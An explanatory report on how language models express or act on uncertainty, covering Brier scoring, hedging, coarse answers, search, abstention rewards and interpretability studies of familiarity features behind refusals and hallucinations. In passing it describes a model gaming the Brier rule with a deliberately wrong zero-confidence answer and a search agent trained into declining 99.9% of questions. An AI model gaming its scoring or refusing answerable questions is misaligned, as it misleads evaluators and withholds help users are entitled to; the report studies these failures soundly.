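Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring gives a model no reason to say "30%" instead of "90%". The Brier rule does. It is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, and in the version that Che and colleagues use, an answer scores

1 − (Y − c)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

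Suppose the model answers "1963" and states a confidence of 0.90. If N was born in 1963, it scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. If not, it scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The answer has a 30% chance of being right, so the expected score is 0.43. If the model states 0.30 instead, it scores 0.51 when right and 0.91 when wrong, which gives an expected score of 0.79. Overstating its confidence therefore lowers the model's expected score by 0.36 points.

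The same holds at every level of confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score works out to

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The model can change only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. Any other value of c lowers the expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

The Brier rule scores only how well the stated confidence matches the outcome, so a model that can also choose its answer can score best by giving one it knows is wrong. It could answer "1763", state a confidence of zero and score a perfect 1, while its honest best guess has an expected score of 0.79. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers when they use the rule in training. If a correct answer earns one extra point, the expected total for an honest model is 1 + p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. The expected total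 is then 1.09 for "1963", about 1.02 for "1962" and only 1.00 for "1763", so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

### The problem of hedging everything

The most serious objection to this view is that a model could attach "I may be wrong" to every answer. The warning would be true and would protect the developer from complaints, but it wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. ChatGPT already displays a general notice asking users to check important facts. Because the notice is the same for every answer, it can't show that the model is much more likely to be right about N's nationality than about N's birth year.

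Supporters agree, and reply that hedges have to vary with confidence. The Brier rule measures the benefit. The model's chances of being right about N's exact year, decade and nationality are 30%, 80% and 97%, an average of 69%. If it claims to be certain of all three answers, its average expected score is 0.69. Saying "69% sure" each time is calibrated across the three questions and raises the score to 0.79, but stating 30%, 80% and 97% raises it to 0.87.

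The overall score in the 2024 experiment isn't as good at detecting blanket hedging. It gives equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1, so a model that sounded exactly 50% sure of everything would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, higher than any of the five models scored. A low score is good evidence that a model sounds too sure, but a fairly high one doesn't prove that its hedges carry information. Yona, Aharoni and Geva separately report a weak link between hedging and confidence, which is more informative than the overall score.

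In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues warn that training might teach a model to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its confidence. Such a model could look quite faithful on a mixed set of famous and obscure people. It would fail on questions about N because the name is always the same, so it would hedge both the nationality and the birth year, or neither. A good test would therefore keep the name fixed, change the fact, and check that the model states N's nationality plainly and hedges the birth year.

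Product teams also worry that users, who like decisive answers, may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues answer that a model can confine its hedging to the details that need it. In a page-long biography of N, it could flag only the birth year as uncertain. This seems right for a biography, but it doesn't help much when the user asks only for the birth year.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

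Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, includes calibration as part of honesty, along with truthfulness and transparency. Its reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as these systems become more capable and influential. Calibration in the usual sense is stricter than faithful uncertainty. A model that kept giving wrong birth years with complete and consistent confidence would be faithful but not calibrated.

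OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In August 2026, the company added a section to it called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On October 29 it reorganized the whole document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

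The revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The Spec is also a statement of intent, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

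The October 2025 version is much more specific about uncertainty. OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm. It should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.

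A model following that version would tell the biographer "I think it was 1963" without giving the 30% figure. This is more natural but much less informative. OpenAI suggests "I think" for any leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, which could cover both an 80% guess at N's decade and a 30% guess at the exact year. A model might also use the phrase at different levels of confidence for novelists and for chemistry.

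In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a string of 32 characters that a standard formula produces from the word. Many programming tutorials print this hash, so the model should give it without hedging, and adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor flaw. If the user asks about "gremlin", whose hash the model hasn't memorized, it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool to compute it. A wrong hash breaks OpenAI's rules even if the model says "I believe" first, though OpenAI considers it worse without those words. Birth years are a harder case because a guessed hash is almost certain to be wrong, and useless if it is, whereas a guess of 1963 has a 30% chance of being right and may be close even if it's wrong.

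The five-step ranking, like the three-step ranking that Kalai and colleagues criticized, doesn't determine how the model should answer questions about N. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.2 and a confident wrong answer −3. The model should then state N's nationality without a hedge, which earns 0.88 points on average, compared with 0.77 with a hedge. It should hedge the birth year, which earns 0.10 on average, because answering "1963" without a hedge loses 1.80. But if a hedged wrong answer loses 0.5 points instead of 0.2, hedging the year loses 0.11 on average and the model should decline to answer. Both sets of points are consistent with OpenAI's ranking. The choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong year does when it comes with a warning, which depends on what readers do with the warning.

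## The view that a model should give the part it knows, then look up the rest

The main attraction of a partial answer is that it includes the uncertainty in the answer itself, so readers can't drop it as they can a separate hedge. A reader who copies "in the 1960s" has an 80% chance of being right. This approach also combines well with a second proposal, that the model should look up whatever it doesn't know. Someone who asks when N was born would get the decade from memory, and the year too if a search finds it.

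Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, add that a hedge can leave unclear which part of an answer is uncertain. If a model's answer is that Einstein was born "probably March 10, 1879", the uncertain part could be the day, the month or the year. The answer "in 1879" shows that the model can support the year.

### Questions with several correct answers

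Most tests of factual knowledge accept an answer at only one level of detail. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue that this hides much of what models know. In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The replies included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". Bils was born in December 1958, so a test that requires the full date would mark all three replies wrong, even though the model got the year right.

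To give credit for such knowledge, they built a test in which each question has a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. They started from EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikidata. For each question, they gave PaLM 2-L, a Google model, Wikidata's short descriptions of the entities in the question and answer, and had it write the list. The accepted answers to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The test has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a hand check of 124 questions, every answer was correct, though some were too obvious to be worth accepting, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

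An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A separate informativeness score gives 1 point for the most specific level, e^(−λ) for the next and e^(−2λ) for the one after, so a larger λ makes the score fall faster. If the year is the most specific level for N, answering "1963" scores 0.30 on average and "in the 1960s" scores 0.80 × e^(−λ), so the decade scores higher when λ is below about 0.98. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, so declining never scores higher than answering, as is also true of most leading benchmarks.

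Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the level of detail, called Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. A language model then reads the answers and states what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. From the three dates for Bils, it should produce "1958".

The results are for two PaLM 2 models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Accepting correct answers at any level of detail, instead of only the most specific, raised measured accuracy by about 5 points for ordinary decoding and nearly 20 for DRAG. With ordinary decoding, the models rarely gave a coarse answer, even when they could have given a correct one, and half of PaLM 2-M's answers were wrong. Prompts that allowed "I don't know" cut its errors to a little over a third, but the model then declined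 up to about 20% of the questions. DRAG made about as few errors and declined only 7%, because about 20% of its replies were correct at a coarser level. However, by subtraction, about 37% of its replies were correct at the finest level, compared with about 45% for ordinary decoding.

DRAG's accuracy held up even for rarely viewed entities when the test accepted coarse answers. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that models know something about very obscure entities, only less precisely. But they also point out that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model that has no facts about someone with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" and often be right about the birthplace, so some of the apparent knowledge of obscure people may be guesses based on their names.

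### Teaching a model to choose the level

Generating many answers before each reply is slow and takes a lot of compute. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four open models to give a suitably precise answer on the first try. They took 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of its most important biographies and asked each model for each person's dates and places of birth and death, 20 times per question. If at least 16 of the 20 answers agreed on a value at some level of detail, they trained the model to give the most specific such value. If the answers were usable but no value reached 16, they trained it to output "I don't know". They didn't check the chosen values against the truth, because the training was meant to match the model's existing beliefs, not teach it new facts.

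N would be a borderline case. On average, 16 of 20 sampled years would fall in the 1960s, which is exactly enough. About 37% of the time, though, fewer than 16 would, and the model would learn to say "in the twentieth century" instead (assuming its other guesses also fall in that century). DRAG would omit the decade more often if "in common" in its second step means shared by every sample, because all ten samples would fall in the 1960s only about 11% of the time.

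Training raised the four models' accuracy on dates by between 9 and 42 percentage points. This proves little by itself, since coarser answers counted as correct and a model could do well by being vague about everyone. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared the trained models with a simpler method, which cut all of the untrained model's answers down to one level of detail, chosen afterward as the one that scored best on the test. The three smaller trained models, with 1.2 to 9 billion parameters, still beat this method on a score that rewards detail and penalizes errors. Ellinger and Groh don't claim the same for the largest, Gemma 4 31B, so it is unclear how much a leading model would gain.

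The better evidence comes from three question sets outside the training topics. On these, all four models were more likely to make their answers less specific when the untrained version had been less confident. This is what one would expect if the models had learned to match detail to confidence, rather than just to give less detail.

A biography of N requires the same choice for many claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that splits a long answer into single claims and estimates the model's confidence in each. For a claim below the confidence threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim, and the system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold. "N was born in 1963" might become "N was born in the 1960s", while the sentence about N's nationality stays unchanged.

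### Whether "the 1960s" is worth saying

A coarse answer can be true but useless, such as "on Earth" in reply to any question about where a person was born. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name removed. "In the 1960s" isn't trivial by this standard, but the standard is low enough that "in the twentieth century" would pass too.

Ellinger and Groh try to measure usefulness directly. Their score treats an answer about a date as a way of narrowing down a span of 1,000 years. If the answer is correct and covers w years, it earns

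log(1,000 ÷ w) ÷ log(1,000 × 365).

Each correct answer's value is divided by the value of naming the exact day, so a full date scores 1 point, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer loses 1 point at any level of precision, and declining to answer scores zero.

The first column of scores below comes from applying this formula to N. The second uses the same formula, but for a case where the person asking already knows the century and wants only the year. Both columns are for a model that is certain of the century.

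| Reply | Chance of being right | Average score, from 1,000 years to a day | Average score, from a century to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1963" | 30% | −0.54 | −0.40 |
| "In the 1960s" | 80% | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| "In the twentieth century" | 100% | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original scale, the best reply about N is "in the twentieth century", the sort of answer the critics have in mind. On the second scale, the best reply is the decade. So a general score can't determine whether a coarse answer is useful, because that depends on what the person already knows. The model has to judge this from the question, and often it can. For example, if someone asks for the birth year of a novelist they call a contemporary, the model doesn't need to tell them the century.

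Partial answers also leave out some of what the model knows. "In the 1960s" doesn't show that 1963 is the most likely year. The biographer would have to pick one of ten birth registers at random, with an 8% chance of finding N in it, instead of the 30% chance with the 1963 register. A model could avoid this by saying "in the 1960s, most likely 1963", but it would then be hedging again, and a careless reader could copy only the year. The decade would also be wrong one time in five, and a reader who sees no warning has no particular reason to check.

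### Searching when confidence is low

The biographer would much rather have the year, and a search might find it. A system can decide when to search much as a filter decides which answers to block, by estimating the model's confidence, perhaps with a probe. When the estimate is too low, the model writes a query, reads the results and answers from them, so the user gets more than "I don't know".

The model might also decide for itself when to search. In one phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues let models abstain without giving them a threshold, then worked out the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. A developer could similarly find the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or search, and check whether it is sensible.

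A search takes time and money, so it should have to earn its cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and the model's best reply without searching is worth v points on average. A search costs k points and finds the right answer with probability s. If it finds nothing, the model falls back on its earlier reply. Searching is then worthwhile when

s(1 − v) > k.

With a one-point penalty for errors, stating N's nationality from memory has an expected score of 0.94. Without a search, the model's best option for the exact year is to decline, which scores zero. A search that succeeds 90% of the time would add about 0.05 points for the nationality and 0.90 for the year. If each search deducts 0.10 points, the model should look up only the year and state the nationality from memory.

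Searching works very well for single facts that are on the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That is close to the maximum, because an estimated 3% or so of the test's own answers are wrong. If a page gives N's birth year, a good model with a search tool will usually find it.

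HalluHard tests longer answers. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models must cite a source for their factual claims. An automatic judge reads the cited source, including PDFs, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is faulty or doesn't support what the model wrote. This is stricter than checking whether a claim is false, because a true claim with the wrong source also fails. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole response.

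The table gives the failure rates of two models with and without web search, in percent.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four fields | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
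| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Research questions: faulty reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Research questions: claim not in the source | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter, although each model did slightly worse with search in one field. The last two rows show that, with search, the models nearly always cited a real source, but about half the time GPT-5.2-thinking still attributed claims to research papers that didn't contain them. Fan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

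A model would make the equivalent mistake about N if it linked to a real interview with N and gave a birth year that the interview never mentions. A reader may trust that year more than a plain guess because it comes with a link.

### When the search finds nothing, or the wrong person

If no page gives N's birth year, the model still has to decline, hedge or give the decade, and it could easily guess instead. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, using the same templates for both. Models tended to decline when the item was invented and to guess when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that real items leave a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. N is in the same position, and an empty search wouldn't remove those traces.

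One drastic approach is to train a model that memorizes almost no facts about entities. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders. The resulting models learned to read and reason but could answer almost no factual questions from memory. Given passages from Wikipedia, they did better than ordinary models trained on the same text with the names left in. On Natural Questions, they scored 44.9 and declined to answer 19% of the time, while the ordinary models scored 35.7 and declined 11% of the time. Both kinds of model scored much lower when the search missed the right passage, but the ordinary model fell further, from 86.1 to 54.3, compared with 89.4 to 62.7 for the model without memorized facts.

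This suggests that remembered facts can interfere with reading the evidence, although the models had only 1.7 billion parameters and may not represent current chatbots. Lacking those facts is also a serious drawback, because a model that doesn't know N can't say "in the 1960s" when the search finds nothing. In one of their tests, Cohen and colleagues let the models decide whether to search, but once they had searched, they had to answer from the results or abstain. That rule makes sense for testing whether a model sticks to its evidence, but a chatbot that followed it would have to withhold a decade it already knew.

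Search can also find the wrong person. When Yona and colleagues matched names in their questions to Wikidata, about 30% had more than one possible entry. They picked the entry with the lowest ID number and later removed cases where the description didn't fit the question. A chatbot that took the first match it found would need a similar check.

A model's partial knowledge can help it tell whether a page it finds is about the right person. Suppose it is 80% sure that a novelist, N, was born in the 1960s and 97% sure of N's nationality. A search turns up a novelist with the same name who was born in 1974, and the model starts with a 10% suspicion that this is someone else. If the chance of a birth year outside the 1960s is 20% for N and 85% for a namesake, Bayes' rule raises the suspicion to 32%. Suppose the page also gives a different nationality from the one the model remembers, which would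 happen 70% of the time with a namesake. If the two clues are independent, the suspicion rises to 92%. The model should then keep looking, or say that it found a different N. It can do this only if it compares the page with what it remembers instead of automatically accepting what the page says.

### Rewarding a search agent for giving up

Developers often train search agents (models that search repeatedly before answering) by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a reward steers it towards the better ones. If only correct answers earn a reward, an agent that has searched in vain has every reason to guess. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried paying it to decline as well. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. Declining earns, before a correction,

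1 − p^γ,

where p is the share of attempts at that question that an earlier version of the agent got right, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the reward for declining is simply one minus the estimated chance of success. Lower values of γ pay less for declining. The correction then cuts the reward if the agent declines more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it if the agent declines too rarely.

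Suppose N was born in 1963 but no page gives the year, so the agent answers from memory, saying "1963" in 30% of attempts. At γ = 1, declining scores 0.70 and guessing 1963 scores 0.30 on average over such questions, so the agent should decline. At γ = 0.2, declining scores only 0.21, so the agent should guess.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with a search tool covering a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. The model had first learned to search from 5,000 successful examples generated by a stronger model. The table's first three columns of figures are percentages averaged over the tests, with the wrong answers calculated by subtraction. The last column is a score per hundred questions, with a point taken off for each wrong answer.

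| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 11.6 |
| γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 29.9 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 14.1 | 29.7 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2, which removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lost few right ones. Their measure combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that were correct. On that measure, γ = 0.2 scores 0.585 and γ = 1 scores 0.561. But with a one-point penalty for errors, γ = 1 scores higher, and a fixed reward of 0.6 does almost as well without estimating anything. So the experiment shows that a reward can control how readily an agent gives up, but not that 0.2 is the right setting, which again depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

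The adjusted reward had a clearer advantage when the model began reinforcement learning without the 5,000 examples. With a fixed reward of only 0.05 for declining, the model learned to decline 99.9% of the questions, presumably because it got some reward for declining while its early answers were mostly wrong. With the adjusted reward at γ = 0.2, it declined 24.6% and got 45.9% right.

None of these rewards gives credit for a partial answer. An agent that searched for N's birth year, found nothing and replied "in the 1960s" would probably get a reward of zero, the same as if it had said 1936. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained this way may decline to answer more often on subjects that models know poorly, such as minority cultures. If the reward gave credit for the decade, people who ask about those subjects would at least get a partial answer.

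### How the four responses differ

Under all four views, the model should simply state N's nationality unless a mistake would have extremely serious consequences. The views differ on how it should answer a question about N's birth year.

| Response | What the model says | Chance of being right | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't know." | – | No wrong year, and no decade |
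| Hedge | "My best guess is 1963, but I'm only about 30% sure." | 30% | The best place to start looking, but a year that is probably wrong |
| Give the part it knows | "In the 1960s; I don't know the exact year." | 80% | A range that is often good enough, with no leading candidate |
| Look it up | "1962, according to N's publisher." | Depends on the page | The exact year and a source to check, if such a page exists and is about this N |

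The replies can be combined, and a model that searches needs one of the other three for when it finds nothing. Their defenders still disagree on several points:

- Whether a model can tell that N's birth year is missing when N's name is so familiar. If it can't, it won't know when to decline, hedge or search.
- Whether training can make a model admit ignorance about the birth year without also making it decline to give the nationality.
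- What people do with "30% sure". If they ignore it, the case for hedging is much weaker, and the case for declining or giving only the decade is stronger.
- How bad a wrong year is compared with no year.
- How much a rough answer is worth, and whether a test should give credit for it or count it as a failure to answer.

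## How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know" inside a model

When a model is asked for a person's birth year, the processing in its layers between reading the name and writing the first word of the reply determines whether it declines to answer. Researchers have traced part of this process in a few models. Some of these models decline by default, and a familiar name weakens that default even when the model lacks the fact.

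### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

As a transformer processes a question, it keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and updates the list in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 entries. An entry rarely means anything by itself, because models represent more concepts than their lists have entries.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands:

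x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list, b is a fixed offset, each d is a pattern (also called a direction), and each a is the strength of its pattern, which is nearly always zero. Researchers call these patterns features and label each one by reading the texts in which it is active. They can also test a direction by steering, which means adding extra amounts of it to the list while the model runs and seeing whether the reply changes.

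An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the model's reply to a single prompt. To draw one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features replace the MLPs. They traced which features raised or lowered which others, then changed the same features in the real model to test the graph's predictions.

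### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 finish sentences about their attributes, such as a film's director. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right, so a player would be "known" if it got the birthplace and team right but not the birth date.

They then looked for features that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types of entity. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

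Misspelled names and altered titles also contain unexpected words, so the features might only have been tracking how predictable the text was. Ferrando and colleagues checked this in three models and found almost no correlation. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The contrast is clear, but nearly half of the new songs didn't activate the unknown-entity feature. (Some of the titles may have matched older text.)

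The known-entity and unknown-entity directions both came from the base model, before Google trained it to act as a chatbot. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version with the unknown-entity direction, it declined almost every question about unknown entities, and even one about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights also made refusals much rarer. These results suggest that chat training taught the model to decline partly by reusing a distinction it had already learned in pretraining.

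The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals at all. The steering was also very strong, about twice the total size of the existing activity. Other strengths sometimes gave odd results. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany". A small push toward "unknown" changed the answer to "Germany", and a push twice as large made the model decline to answer. A push five times as large as the first made it call Barnhorst a soccer player.

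### What familiarity does to recall

The same directions also affected how the model retrieves facts. Attention consists of many separate units called heads. Two heads in Gemma 2 2B carry a named entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "basketball".

Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering toward "unknown" reduced their attention to known names, and steering toward "known" increased their attention to unknown names. The result was weaker in Gemma 2 9B. There, the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than only one of ten random features, though the second-best feature outperformed nine of them.

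If N's name activates the known-entity signal, these heads should retrieve what the model has stored about N, even if that doesn't include the birth year. They might carry N's nationality, genre or period to the end of the prompt, where the model could use it to make a plausible guess. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this, because they had no separate group for entities the model only partly knows.

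Gemma 2 2B was also asked directly whether it knew an entity, for example, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." It leaned toward "yes" even for entities it didn't know. Steering shifted these answers too, though only slightly for unknown entities. So the model had an internal signal that the name was unfamiliar, but its answers mostly didn't reflect it.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

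Lindsey and colleagues looked at where refusals come from in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they had it simply continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they put the same question to it as a chatbot, it apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Their account of the difference has four steps:

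1. The format of a conversation activates features for the assistant's role. These activate "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model answers.

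The word "sport" also activates features that push the model to name a sport. The push to decline is stronger for Batkin, but for the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "known" features suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues compared four prompts. Two asked which sport someone plays. Of the other two, one asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, and the other asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher.

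| Person | "Can't answer" features | Reply | Effect of changing the "known" features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Active | Declined | Activating them made the model name a sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Weak or inactive | "Basketball" | Inhibiting them sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Josh Batson | Active | Declined | Activating them made the model invent an answer |
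| Andrej Karpathy | Partly suppressed | Named a paper by other people | Inhibiting them strongly made the model decline |

In the Batson case, the effect grew as the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, as expected if those features suppressed the refusal.

### The Karpathy case

The prompt about Karpathy is the closest of the four to a question about N. The model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, such errors can happen when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. But here the model had partial knowledge, as a model does of N. It evidently connected Karpathy with deep learning, which made the wrong answer plausible.

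Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though much more weakly, and still inhibited the features that would have made the model decline. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed these "known" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. They conclude that the model was familiar with the name and wrongly guessed from this that it could name a paper.

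This is the best evidence that a familiar name can cause a hallucination, because the error occurred naturally and the researchers then reversed it. But it is a single case, and suppressing the same kind of features also made the model give a hesitant answer about Jordan, whose sport it could otherwise name. Enough suppression may produce hesitant answers about anyone, so the refusal about Karpathy doesn't prove that the features' weak natural activity caused the error.

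If the account is right, it explains why the model has such difficulty with N's birth year. Suppose the default push to decline has a strength of 10, and the model declines whenever more than 5 remains. N's name removes 7, leaving 3, so the model answers questions about both N's nationality and birth year. If a developer weakened the name's effect from 7 to 4, 6 would remain and the model would decline both. A signal that depends only on the name can't make the model answer one question and decline the other.

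Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy when the model didn't have a correct answer, although their label suggests that some might respond to the particular question as well as the name. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess based on the entity. They expect more advanced models may do better.

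### Whether the model normally uses these features

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account. They had to change features by amounts that were large compared with their natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the simple version of the account predicts it would. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show whether a familiar name changes what the attention heads retrieve, which is the effect Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

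The most serious problem is the size of the interventions, because a large enough one might make a model decline through a mechanism it never uses on its own. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the two published features in Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the original steering result, raising the chat model's refusal rate on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-entity feature, at the name only, to a value near the top of its natural range, the refusal rate rose by just 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A value far beyond that range raised it by 12 points.

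They also swapped feature values between 148 pairs of matched questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. The model declined questions about unknown entities 28 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown-entity question to its match reproduced only 12% of that difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. Setting a separate refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the test can detect natural effects.

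Another of their experiments tested whether the known-entity feature also carries facts about the entity. Models answer questions about a video game better when the prompt uses its common name, such as Battlefield Play4Free, than when it uses a rare one, such as BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activity at the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it, so the feature signals that a name is familiar without carrying the model's stored facts about the entity.

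So the two features in Gemma reliably indicate familiarity, but by themselves they don't explain well why the model declines. Familiarity itself may still matter. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between a model's activity on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the values of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals. Doing the reverse removed only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information or compensate for the change. In Gemma, the two figures were 27% and 61%. Such uneven effects might arise if the tendency to decline depends on many overlapping signals and only one is changed. Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku changed whole groups of features, which may capture more of the mechanism, but nobody has reported Che and Li's test on that model.

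### Replications in other models

Researchers have found signals of familiarity in several newer models, but have had mixed results using these signals to control refusals. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied Qwen3.6-27B, which is much larger than the Gemma models. One feature separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.81 (chance is 0.5), but changing that feature alone didn't make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better. Removing 200 features made its answers worse. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to zero. By contrast, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction could both increase and decrease refusals.

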